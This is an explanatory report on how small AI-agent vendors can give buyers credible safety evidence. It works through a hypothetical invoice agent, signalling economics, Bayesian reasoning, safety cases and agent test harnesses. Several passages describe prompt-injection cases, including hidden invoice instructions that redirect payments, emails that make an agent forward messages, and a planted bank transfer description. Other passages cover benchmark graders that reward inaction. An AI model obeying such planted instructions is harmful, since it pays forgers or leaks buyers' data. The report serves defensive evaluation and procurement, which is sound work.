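# What safety evidence small developers of AI agents can credibly provide

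## Small agent vendors and the buyers who cannot check them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human input at each step. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices opens the email, looks up the order, updates the accounts and schedules the payment. The model works out each step after completing the previous one, whereas a chatbot stops once it has answered a question. Small companies sell such agents to other businesses. They usually rent a model from a large AI developer and write their own software around it.

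A business that buys an AI agent gives it access to mail, records and sometimes money, but generally cannot inspect it. The business has to rely on assurance, which means grounds for believing a claim about a product, supplied to someone who cannot check the claim directly. The safety mark on an electric kettle is a familiar example, since hardly any buyer could test the wiring. Buyers of agents get a mixture of vendor documents, test results, certificates and contract terms, which vary widely in how much they prove. The problem is worst when both sides are small, because the vendor has little money to produce evidence and the buyer has nobody to read it.

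### The layers of an agent product

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes today's agents as compound systems. Each is built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that the vendor usually rents over the internet. The vendor's own code around the model, called the scaffold, consists of prompts (standing written instructions to the model), tool connections, memory, permissions and checks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides agents up similarly, but calls the scaffold a harness and adds the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic, itself a model developer, warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured scaffold, a tool with too much power or an exposed environment.

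When one company sells an agent to another, its parts have different owners. The model developer trains the model and can change it. The vendor writes the scaffold. The tools mostly belong to other firms, such as the mail provider, the maker of the accounting program and the bank. The buyer decides which mailbox the agent may open and which payments need a person's approval.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with HubSpot's Breeze agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them, so HubSpot and the customer each make part of the finished agent and neither can fully see the other's part. A small vendor is in HubSpot's position but has much less influence with the model developer.

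### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company of five people sells an agent that reads supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders and schedules payments. When an invoice arrives by email, the model picks out the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the order number. The scaffold then looks for a matching order. If it finds one, the agent schedules the payment for the due date, and if not, it asks a person. One of the company's 50 customers is a wholesaler with 40 employees, 2,000 invoices a month and no security staff. If someone at the wholesaler spent two minutes checking each invoice after the agent, it would take about 67 hours a month, which is much of the work the wholesaler bought the agent to avoid.

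| Layer | In the invoice agent | Who controls it | What the others cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Reads each invoice and picks the next step | The model developer | Most details of its training, and what exactly changed in an update |
| Scaffold | Prompts, matching rules, payment limits, logs | The vendor | The code and prompts, unless the vendor shows them |
| Tools | Mailbox, accounting program, bank connection | Mostly other software companies and the bank | Faults and changes inside each service |
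| Buyer's settings | Supplier list, approval threshold, who receives alerts | The wholesaler | Whether anyone reads the alerts or keeps the supplier list current |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a law paper on who should answer for an agent's actions, describes how knowledge is divided among the firms that develop, adapt and use a model. Developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model to a particular job are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they do this work in the settings where harm occurs. The business that uses the result understands the job best but may not know about failures that the other firms have already found.

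Some of this ignorance comes from commercial secrecy, and some from companies not realising that they have created a risk. Reed and colleagues also point to risks that come from how the parts interact rather than from any single company. Suppose the model developer tunes its model to follow written directions more readily, the vendor passes the full text of every invoice to the model, including the small print, and the wholesaler requires human approval only above $5,000. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they could let a forger obtain $4,900 without anyone looking at the invoice.

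More openness from the model developer would not close that gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. Small vendors, in turn, have limited access to information about the underlying model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies that sell AI to US local governments, found that vendors building on rented models often could not get information about training data, licences or the model's internals, even when a customer asked for it.

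### What could go wrong

Even without an attacker, the agent could pay the wrong party because the model misreads a digit or the scaffold matches an invoice to a supplier with a similar name. At 2,000 invoices a month, an error rate of one in a thousand means two wrong payments a month. A buyer should compare this with the risk of leaving the work to a busy clerk. Clerks also make mistakes, and fraudsters also try to fool them. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 750 US finance and accounting staff. Of these, 70% said fraudsters had targeted, or might have targeted, their organisation's payments in the previous two years. That figure combines known attempts with possible ones, and Yooz, which published the survey, sells invoice software.

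Prompt injection is a newer problem. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as an email or an invoice, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a case almost identical to the wholesaler's. A legitimate-looking invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and the payment goes to the attacker.

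This attack, known as prompt injection, works because a language model receives the vendor's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as data, so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent marking. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to give priority to some instructions or by labeling outside content. But David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent it, and recommends ordinary code that limits what the agent can do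 once someone has fooled it. For the invoice agent, such code might refuse any payment to an account that is not already on the supplier list.

David C tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, so the wholesaler has reason to trust a vendor less if it promises immunity. A claim that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account even when fooled is narrower and much easier to believe.

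Attackers have already begun to try this outside the laboratory. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoice emails, observed by the email security firm Sublime Security in October 2026, that contained hidden instructions meant for email-reading agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a few months earlier the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Stronger models are not a sufficient defence. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a test at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' spending limits. None of these articles reports how often such attacks succeed against working invoice agents, which is what the wholesaler would most like to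 know.

The agent could also leak data. It handles bank details, prices and contracts, and an attacker can plant an instruction to send those out as easily as one to make a payment. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A leak doesn't require an attacker either, since all 50 customers use the same vendor's software and a fault in it could show one customer's invoices to another.

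The developer of the rented model can also update or replace it without notice, so the agent may begin to handle some invoices differently even though the vendor's own code hasn't changed. Staufer and colleagues list safety regressions, outages and price changes among the dangers of so many products depending on a few models. All 50 customers could receive the change on the same day, and any tests the vendor ran before then would apply to an older product. A buyer therefore needs to know exactly which product version, model, tools, data and period each piece of evidence covers.

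### What agent developers make public

The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of what developers disclose. For the first of its two editions, Casper and colleagues recorded 33 fields of information on 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. They found a published safety policy for 13 systems, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. Information on what the systems could do was much easier to find, and 47 had public documentation.

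The 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth, with 45 fields for each of 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and correspondence with the developers, and did not test the agents. Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, containment, the risks assessed, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, vulnerability reporting, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. The gaps were widest for business workflow agents, the type most like the invoice agent, where 69 of 104 safety fields were empty. The companies behind these products tended to treat safety as legal compliance and data security, and seldom published tests of how their agents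 behave.

The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed absence, so an empty field does not mean that no one ran a test. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The two editions do not show a trend, because the researchers changed the entry rules and most of the fields in between.

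A more serious limit of the index is that it leaves out small vendors. To enter the 2025 edition, an agent needed heavy search traffic, a large following on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several recognised groups of AI companies. It also had to be general-purpose. The five-person company would be too small to qualify, and its agent handles only invoices. Staufer and colleagues say that smaller agents may follow different patterns. Small firms may disclose even less because they have no staff for it, but they may also show serious customers things that they never post on a website.

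Kuehnert and colleagues studied vendors closer to this size. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, asks vendors to complete a form of 23 open questions about their AI systems. The researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and buyers. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at organisations with 50 people or fewer. Of the 39 forms, 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number with little supporting detail, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset. The forms cover many kinds of AI product besides agents. Vendors feared that competitors would read their answers, and several regarded their prompts and methods as their main commercial asset, which gave them a reason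 to withhold the information buyers most need to examine.

### What buyers ask for

Large buyers have begun to press vendors harder. Okta's *Survey* (2026) covers 150 IT and security decision-makers questioned in January 2026. Of these, 83% were worried about data leakage, 80% were worried about excessive access, and 69% said security concerns were slowing their use of agents. While 98% expected to consider controls on agents when renewing software contracts, only 17% called such controls a significant requirement. Okta sells access-control products and used the survey to promote a protocol it favors, so the results may overstate demand for access controls. SecurityPal (2026), which answers buyers' security questionnaires for vendors, saw questions become more technical and more often based on scenarios, but saw no meaningful increase in new kinds of evidence.

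The wholesaler has nobody who could write such a questionnaire or judge the answers. It resembles the smallest public buyer in Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews, a city whose finance specialist did not want to hear how the AI worked and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" Such buyers fall back on credentials they recognise. The public agencies often relied on ISO certificates or on SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls, as a rough sign of good practice, although neither was evidence of how the AI model behaved.

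### Who does the checking

Evidence about the invoice agent can come from the vendor, the wholesaler or someone independent of both. Auditors call these first-party, second-party and third-party checks.

A first-party check is the vendor's own declaration. The five people write that they ran 500 invoices through the agent and that it paid the right account every time. This declaration is easy to make and may well be true. But a careless vendor could send the wholesaler the same sentence, so disclosure alone may not persuade the wholesaler.

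A second-party check is one the wholesaler does itself. For instance, it could give the agent 200 of last year's invoices and compare the accounts it chooses with the ones the wholesaler actually paid. This requires no security expertise, and it uses the wholesaler's own suppliers and settings, which no one else can provide. The trial would catch frequent errors but probably miss rare ones. It reveals nothing about prompt injection unless somebody plants an instruction in an invoice.

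The wholesaler would want a third party for that. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the authors' company, Blue41, tested the AI assistant of the Dutch bank Bunq. Blue41 found that anyone could plant instructions in the description of a €0.02 transfer. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, those instructions could make the assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. Blue41 sells this kind of security work and wrote the account itself, so the case is good evidence that outsiders can find such a fault but doesn't show how many they miss.

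Independent checks remain uncommon. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that companies test their own agents for resistance to prompt injection, each by its own methods, and that no one independently verifies the results. Staufer and colleagues did find records of some third-party testing for three of the 30 agents they studied, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. A small vendor still has a financial reason to want an outside check, because it can pay for one test and show the result to all 50 customers, whereas 50 separate trials would take up its customers' time and a lot of its own. But the outside tester examines the agent as the vendor has set it up, so only the wholesaler can find out whether its supplier list is current and its approval threshold is low enough.

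## What makes a safety claim credible

A safety claim is credible to the extent that it would be hard for a vendor with an unsafe product to make. Economists developed much of this reasoning in the 1970s and early 1980s while studying markets where only the seller knows how good a product is.

### Markets that hide quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers the same price for both, based on their average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

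In Akerlof's model this continues until nobody trades. Car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price.

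Businesses do buy AI agents, so this market has not collapsed, but a milder version of the problem can still drive out careful vendors. Call a vendor sound if its agent is as safe as the vendor claims. As an invented example, suppose the wholesaler would pay $12,000 a year for a sound vendor's invoice agent and $4,000 for an unsound one's, and thinks 60% of vendors are sound. It will offer $8,800 (0.6 × $12,000 + 0.4 × $4,000) to a vendor it knows nothing about. If careful work brings a sound vendor's costs to $10,000 per customer, that vendor loses $1,200 at this price, while a careless vendor with costs of $3,000 makes $5,800. The sound vendor is priced out even though the wholesaler would pay $12,000 for a product it could trust.

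Akerlof listed some institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, and licences set a minimum standard for doctors and barbers. A new five-person company has little or no brand reputation, so it has to rely on other kinds of assurance.

The buyer of a used car at least discovers its faults before long. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, describes the usual classification, in which buyers can judge some goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them and others, such as wine, by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repairs are a common example, since the driver may never learn whether the old part needed replacing.

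An invoice agent is partly a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after using it. The wholesaler will hear about late or missing payments when suppliers complain, but it will not find out whether the agent would resist a forged invoice that nobody has sent yet, and it may never learn that its price lists leaked.

### Signals that cost an unsafe vendor more

A sound vendor needs a way to stand out that an unsound one will not copy. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this is possible by modeling employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other 2. The money and effort required to get an amount of education y total y for the less productive group and only y/2 for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education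 reaches a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive applicant who studies up to the threshold gets 2 − y\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying if y\* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. So with any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and the employer's belief about education is correct.

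In this example, education doesn't make anyone more productive. It separates the groups only because it costs one of them more. If the costs were equal, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Signals can also be wasteful. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the productive applicants spend more on education and gives the employer no new information. A buyer that demands 300 answers when 30 would separate the vendors creates the same kind of waste.

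A careless vendor can claim on its website that its agent is secure as easily as a careful one can. To pass a demanding test with forged invoices, though, a vendor whose code already blocks payments to unlisted accounts may need only small repairs, while a careless one might have to rebuild its product. Unlike the education in Spence's example, such a test also measures something the buyer cares about directly.

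### What silence reveals

Some vendors publish no results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a rational buyer would assume the worst of such sellers. For example, suppose a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with any apples discloses the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them.

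This argument needs conditions that the market for AI agents lacks. If they held, competition would already have filled most of the empty safety fields in the AI Agent Index. Grossman's result applies to statements that cost almost nothing to make or to verify, such as the weight of a diamond. It doesn't apply to a doctor's claim to be the best in the world or a vendor's claim that "our agent is secure", because nobody can say exactly what would make either claim false. Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can tell when the seller is withholding information, but the wholesaler doesn't know which tests the vendor ran, or whether it ran any.

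People also tend to trust silence too much, even when the conditions hold. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it. About 95% of those with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet, and they earned more by doing so because receivers then guessed too high.

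Over 45 rounds, the participants' behavior reached the theoretical prediction only when they learned the true number after every round. General statistics on how often senders had disclosed each number were not enough. Buyers of agents rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a vendor left undisclosed. Some also do not know which defects to look for, so a wholesaler that has never heard of prompt injection will not notice that a vendor's brochure omits it. In a theoretical model, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014, *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*) found that a seller becomes less likely to disclose a defect as more of its customers are unaware that such a defect is possible.

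More disclosure doesn't necessarily help. In *Complex Disclosure*, a later experiment by the same three economists, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated the report was. They chose complex reports more than half the time and profited from the receivers' mistakes. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favorable ones. If a vendor ran 40 tests and describes three, the wholesaler should assume that the other 37 went no better than the worst of those three. The wholesaler would learn more by choosing the three tests itself.

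Grossman suggested warranties for cases where quality is too hard to describe or verify. A buyer can't judge how well a car was built but can see that it has broken down, so the buyer has reason to suspect a seller who refuses a full warranty against breakdowns. This assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Losses from an invoice agent also depend on how well the wholesaler maintains its supplier list and on whether an attack occurs, so even a vendor with a sound agent has good reason to limit its warranty.

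### Four questions about any piece of evidence

A buyer can turn these arguments into four questions.

1. Could an unsafe vendor produce it as cheaply? This is Spence's condition. If the answer is yes, the evidence should hardly change the buyer's mind, however impressive it looks.
2. Who ran the check? A vendor that tests its own agent decides which results to show, and it usually pays the outside tester as well.
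3. Does its scope match what the buyer will use? A true result can concern last year's model, a version with different tools, or the company's office network.
4. Who loses if it is false? Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputations and brand names as private devices that give sellers a reason to keep promises without a court to enforce them. A five-person company has less reputation to lose than a large one, so a contract, an insurer or a tester with its own name at stake may have to supply the penalty.

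How much each question matters depends on the claim. The wholesaler can check for itself that the agent asks for approval above $5,000, so it hardly matters who else has checked. It cannot easily test whether the agent resists forged invoices, so the first two questions matter much more for that claim.

### How far evidence should move a buyer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the first question matters. If S means that the vendor is sound, U that it is unsound and E that it has the evidence, then

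P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | U) × P(U)]

Suppose a wholesaler thinks that 60 of 100 vendors are sound and 40 are not. If 95% of the sound vendors and 80% of the unsound ones hold a security badge, then 57 sound vendors and 32 unsound ones hold it. A vendor with the badge therefore has a 57 in 89 chance of being sound, or about 64%, which is only four percentage points above the wholesaler's original estimate.

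If 90% of sound vendors but only 15% of unsound ones can produce stronger evidence, such as a pass in a hard outside test, then 54 sound vendors and six unsound ones have it. The estimated chance that a vendor with this evidence is sound rises to 90%.

| Evidence | Sound vendors that have it | Unsound vendors that have it | Chance of being sound with it | Chance of being sound without it | Wholesaler's offer to a vendor that has it |
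|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% | About $9,100 |
| Stronger evidence | 90% | 15% | 90% | 15% | $11,200 |

The last column uses the invented prices from the lemons example. At those prices, a sound vendor still cannot cover its $10,000 costs with the badge alone, but it can with the stronger evidence.

The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.2 for the badge (95/80) and 6 for the stronger evidence (90/15). Milgrom proved that one piece of evidence is more favorable than another, whatever the buyer believed beforehand, if and only if it has the higher ratio in every comparison of better with worse quality. Ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent, so the wholesaler would need eleven independent badges to reach 90%. In practice, eleven badges based on the vendor's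 answers to similar questionnaires would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A badge that nearly every vendor holds is more informative when it is missing. Only three of the 11 vendors without one are sound, so it makes sense for the wholesaler to ask why a vendor lacks the badge but give little weight to its presence.

By the same arithmetic, one satisfied customer is weak evidence. Suppose an unsound agent causes a visible loss at a given customer in 5% of years and a sound one in 1%. A year without a visible loss then has a ratio of 0.99/0.95, which raises the estimate that the agent is sound from 60% to about 61%. Clean years at all 50 of the vendor's customers would raise it to about 92% if their experiences were independent. They aren't quite independent, because all 50 run the same software and a single new attack could hit them together. The wholesaler would also need to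 hear from all 50, but a vendor asked for references will usually offer three satisfied customers.

Some badges have had a ratio below one, so holding the badge was a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman judged the sites' conduct using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems signed up with fresh email addresses to count the resulting spam, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware. Edelman's online summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covers more than 500,000 leading sites. Of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

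Edelman argued that this happened because TRUSTe required little beyond what the law and the credit card networks already did, so bad sites, which had the most to gain from looking respectable, could easily get the seal. According to one report, TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. BBBOnline, a competing certifier with somewhat stricter rules, did better, and its seal had some positive value. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That doesn't really answer Edelman, since a certifier can demand changes from everyone and still attract worse applicants than average.

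A better defense of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what the seal covered. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But Edelman thought users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If they did, this defense implies that the seal misled them about what it covered. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and about 95% of TRUSTe's sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is still a strong reason not to assume that any certificate is better than none.

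### Whether costly evidence favors rich vendors

One objection is that expensive evidence may show only that a vendor has money. At the invented price of $11,200 per customer, the sound vendor has $1,200 left after its costs. With 50 customers, that comes to $60,000 a year, enough to pay for a $40,000 outside test. A sound vendor with five customers has $6,000 and can't afford the test, although its agent is just as safe. A careless vendor with 50 customers and costs of $3,000 per customer would have $410,000 left at the same price. If money alone could buy the evidence, the careless vendor would be best able to buy it.

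Spence's model, however, requires only that a signal cost bad sellers more than good ones, so it needn't be expensive for good sellers. Spence also noted that a signal's cost can be related to one kind of ability and not to another. The cost of a certificate that mostly requires paperwork, for example, may depend on whether a vendor has compliance staff, which is weak evidence of how its agent treats a forged invoice.

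The best evidence for a small vendor would be cheap to produce if its agent is safe and very hard to produce if it isn't. A $500 test that unsafe agents nearly always fail is better than a $40,000 one that they fail just as often, because more small vendors with safe agents will take it. But a low price also makes it easier for a vendor to repeat the test until its agent passes by luck, so the buyer should ask how many times the vendor ran it.

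Buyers should also be careful about what they infer from a small vendor's lack of expensive evidence. Suppose that among very small companies, only 30% of sound vendors and 5% of unsound ones have had the outside test. The ratio is still 6, so a pass still raises the estimate from 60% to 90%. But the lack of a test lowers it only to about 53%, compared with 15% in the earlier example. The objection therefore holds for high fixed fees and for buyers who treat every missing certificate as proof that a vendor is unsound, but it does not undermine signals whose cost depends on safety itself.

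### Safety cases and verifiable claims

Test results, badges and contract terms each support a narrower claim than "this agent is safe", and a buyer needs to know how they fit together. A safety case is a document that explains how. It states a claim about a particular system in a particular use, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

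For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it can pay only accounts on the wholesaler's supplier list, even if an invoice has fooled the model. The argument would be that every payment passes through ordinary code that checks the account against the list, and that the agent has no other route to the bank. The evidence might be the code itself, the bank connection's permission settings and the results of a test with forged invoices.

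Writing out the argument makes it easier to spot what is missing. Here, the agent might be able to edit the supplier list. An attacker could have it change a supplier's account number before making the payment, as in the hidden-instruction attack that *A2AS* describes, and the payment would pass the check. The vendor therefore needs to make a second claim, with its own evidence, that only a person at the wholesaler can change the list. Without the written argument, a buyer who saw a perfect test score might not think to ask about the list.

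A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review (2009) Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A careless vendor can also write a persuasive argument, particularly with help from an AI model, so the four questions apply to a safety case as much as to a badge.

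*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) applied similar ideas to AI companies. It argued that published ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether a company followed them. Developers should instead make verifiable claims, which are statements that are specific enough to be proved false and that others can assess using evidence and arguments. Its recommendations for supporting such claims included outside audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), rewards for people who report faults, shared records of incidents, and audit trails.

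A public AI Incident Database opened later in 2020, and large developers now routinely use red teams, but outside checks have spread more slowly. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the format to advanced AI and describes several kinds of argument that a developer could make. One of them, which the invoice claim uses, is that controls outside the model keep the system safe even if the model misbehaves. Much of this writing is meant for large model developers, whose safety cases can be long and technical. The invoice claim, its argument and a list of the evidence would fit on one page that the wholesaler's bookkeeper could read.

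## Test results that vendors publish about their own agents

The invoice agent's safety case included a test with forged invoices. A small vendor may well run such a test itself and publish a result such as "no wrong payments in 300 invoices" on its website. How much that result proves depends on how the vendor tested the agent and which results it left out.

### How a test harness works

A test harness is the code, tasks, simulated environment and scoring rules that a tester uses to examine an agent. The invoice vendor could build and use one in six steps.

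1. Write the tasks. Each task is an invoice with a known correct outcome, such as paying $1,240 to a listed supplier or asking a person because no order matches.
2. Simulate the tools. The agent connects to an imitation mailbox, accounting program and bank, so it can make payments without moving money. The harness resets them before each task.
3. Add attacks. The tester plants instructions in some of the invoices, for example to change a supplier's account number.
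4. Score the results. Code compares the imitation bank's records with the correct outcome.
5. Apply the pass mark, such as at most one wrong payment in 300. The vendor should choose it before seeing any results.
6. Write the report, with the counts and the exact version of the agent.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a free public harness for prompt injection tests that works in much the same way. Its simulated bank has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill in a text file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 attack cases for the bank. AgentDojo also simulates an office suite, a travel agency and the chat program Slack, which brings the total to 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more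 than 900 cases.

AgentDojo scores each case with ordinary code that inspects the simulated records. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an AI model as the grader because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the grader too. They report three numbers: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

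A vendor that publishes only the last number can mislead buyers, since an agent that never pays anyone would score a perfect 0%. Real defenses have a milder form of this problem. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two filters that remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. The filters also removed text the agent needed, and the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer of its ordinary tasks.

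### Public test suites and their flaws

In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. Some newer models almost completely resist its standard attack, a fixed message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. Ma and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense. A vendor that builds its agent on this model could therefore publish an excellent AgentDojo score even if its own scaffold contained no protection.

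Different attacks on the same tasks can succeed far more often. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that an attack on the planning stage succeeded 50.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Test results also depend on where the attack text is placed. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical attack text either in the data that a tool returned or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Moving the text reversed which model looked safer in 35 of the 78 pairwise comparisons among 13 models. Google's Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attack in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the data and 74.6% when it was in the description. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. For most models, testing only the data would miss little, since the median model's rate in its worse position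 was only 1.4 percentage points above its rate for data. But a vendor that plants text only in data such as invoices will not find out whether its model is one of the exceptions.

The other well-known suite is τ-bench (tau-bench), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. An AI model plays a customer, and the benchmark checks whether the agent made the right changes to a simulated company database. This tests whether an agent can follow a company's rules and finish the job, rather than whether it can resist an attacker. Sierra Research's *tau3-bench* (2026), the current version, has 375 tasks covering airlines, retail, telecoms and banking.

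The new banking tasks are difficult because the agent has to find the right procedure among 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model completed about 25% of them at launch, and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3%, on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* results page.

These scores come from models doing someone else's tasks, so they are weak evidence about an invoice agent. A high score on public tests may not even carry over to ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The invoice vendor would do better to add its own tools and invoices to the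 AgentDojo framework, whose design allows this.

Public test suites also contain mistakes. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have faulty grading or instructions. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade it to cancel. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26 tasks. Sierra has since made its own corrections, many of them based on outside audits.

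Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 verdicts from four benchmark suites and found 92 of them wrong. For 112 retail tasks from the second version of τ-bench, 11 verdicts were wrong, with eight successful runs marked as failures and three failed runs marked as passes. In one task, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the customer to a person. The harness recorded a success because it checked only that the database had not changed. *Veritas* (2026) also identifies tasks in the same version of τ-bench whose checker does not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

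Two of the four people who wrote *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* work for an AI company, and the paper proposes its own replacement benchmark. But others have found similar faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, the scoring in seven and the reporting in all ten.

A harness built by five people will probably have such faults too. Tests with forged invoices are especially likely to reward inaction, because an agent that crashes whenever it opens a forged invoice will never pay the forger. The vendor should therefore check some of the harness's verdicts by hand. The expert reviewers needed about 11 minutes per task, so checking 50 tasks would take roughly nine hours.

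### What a clean run proves

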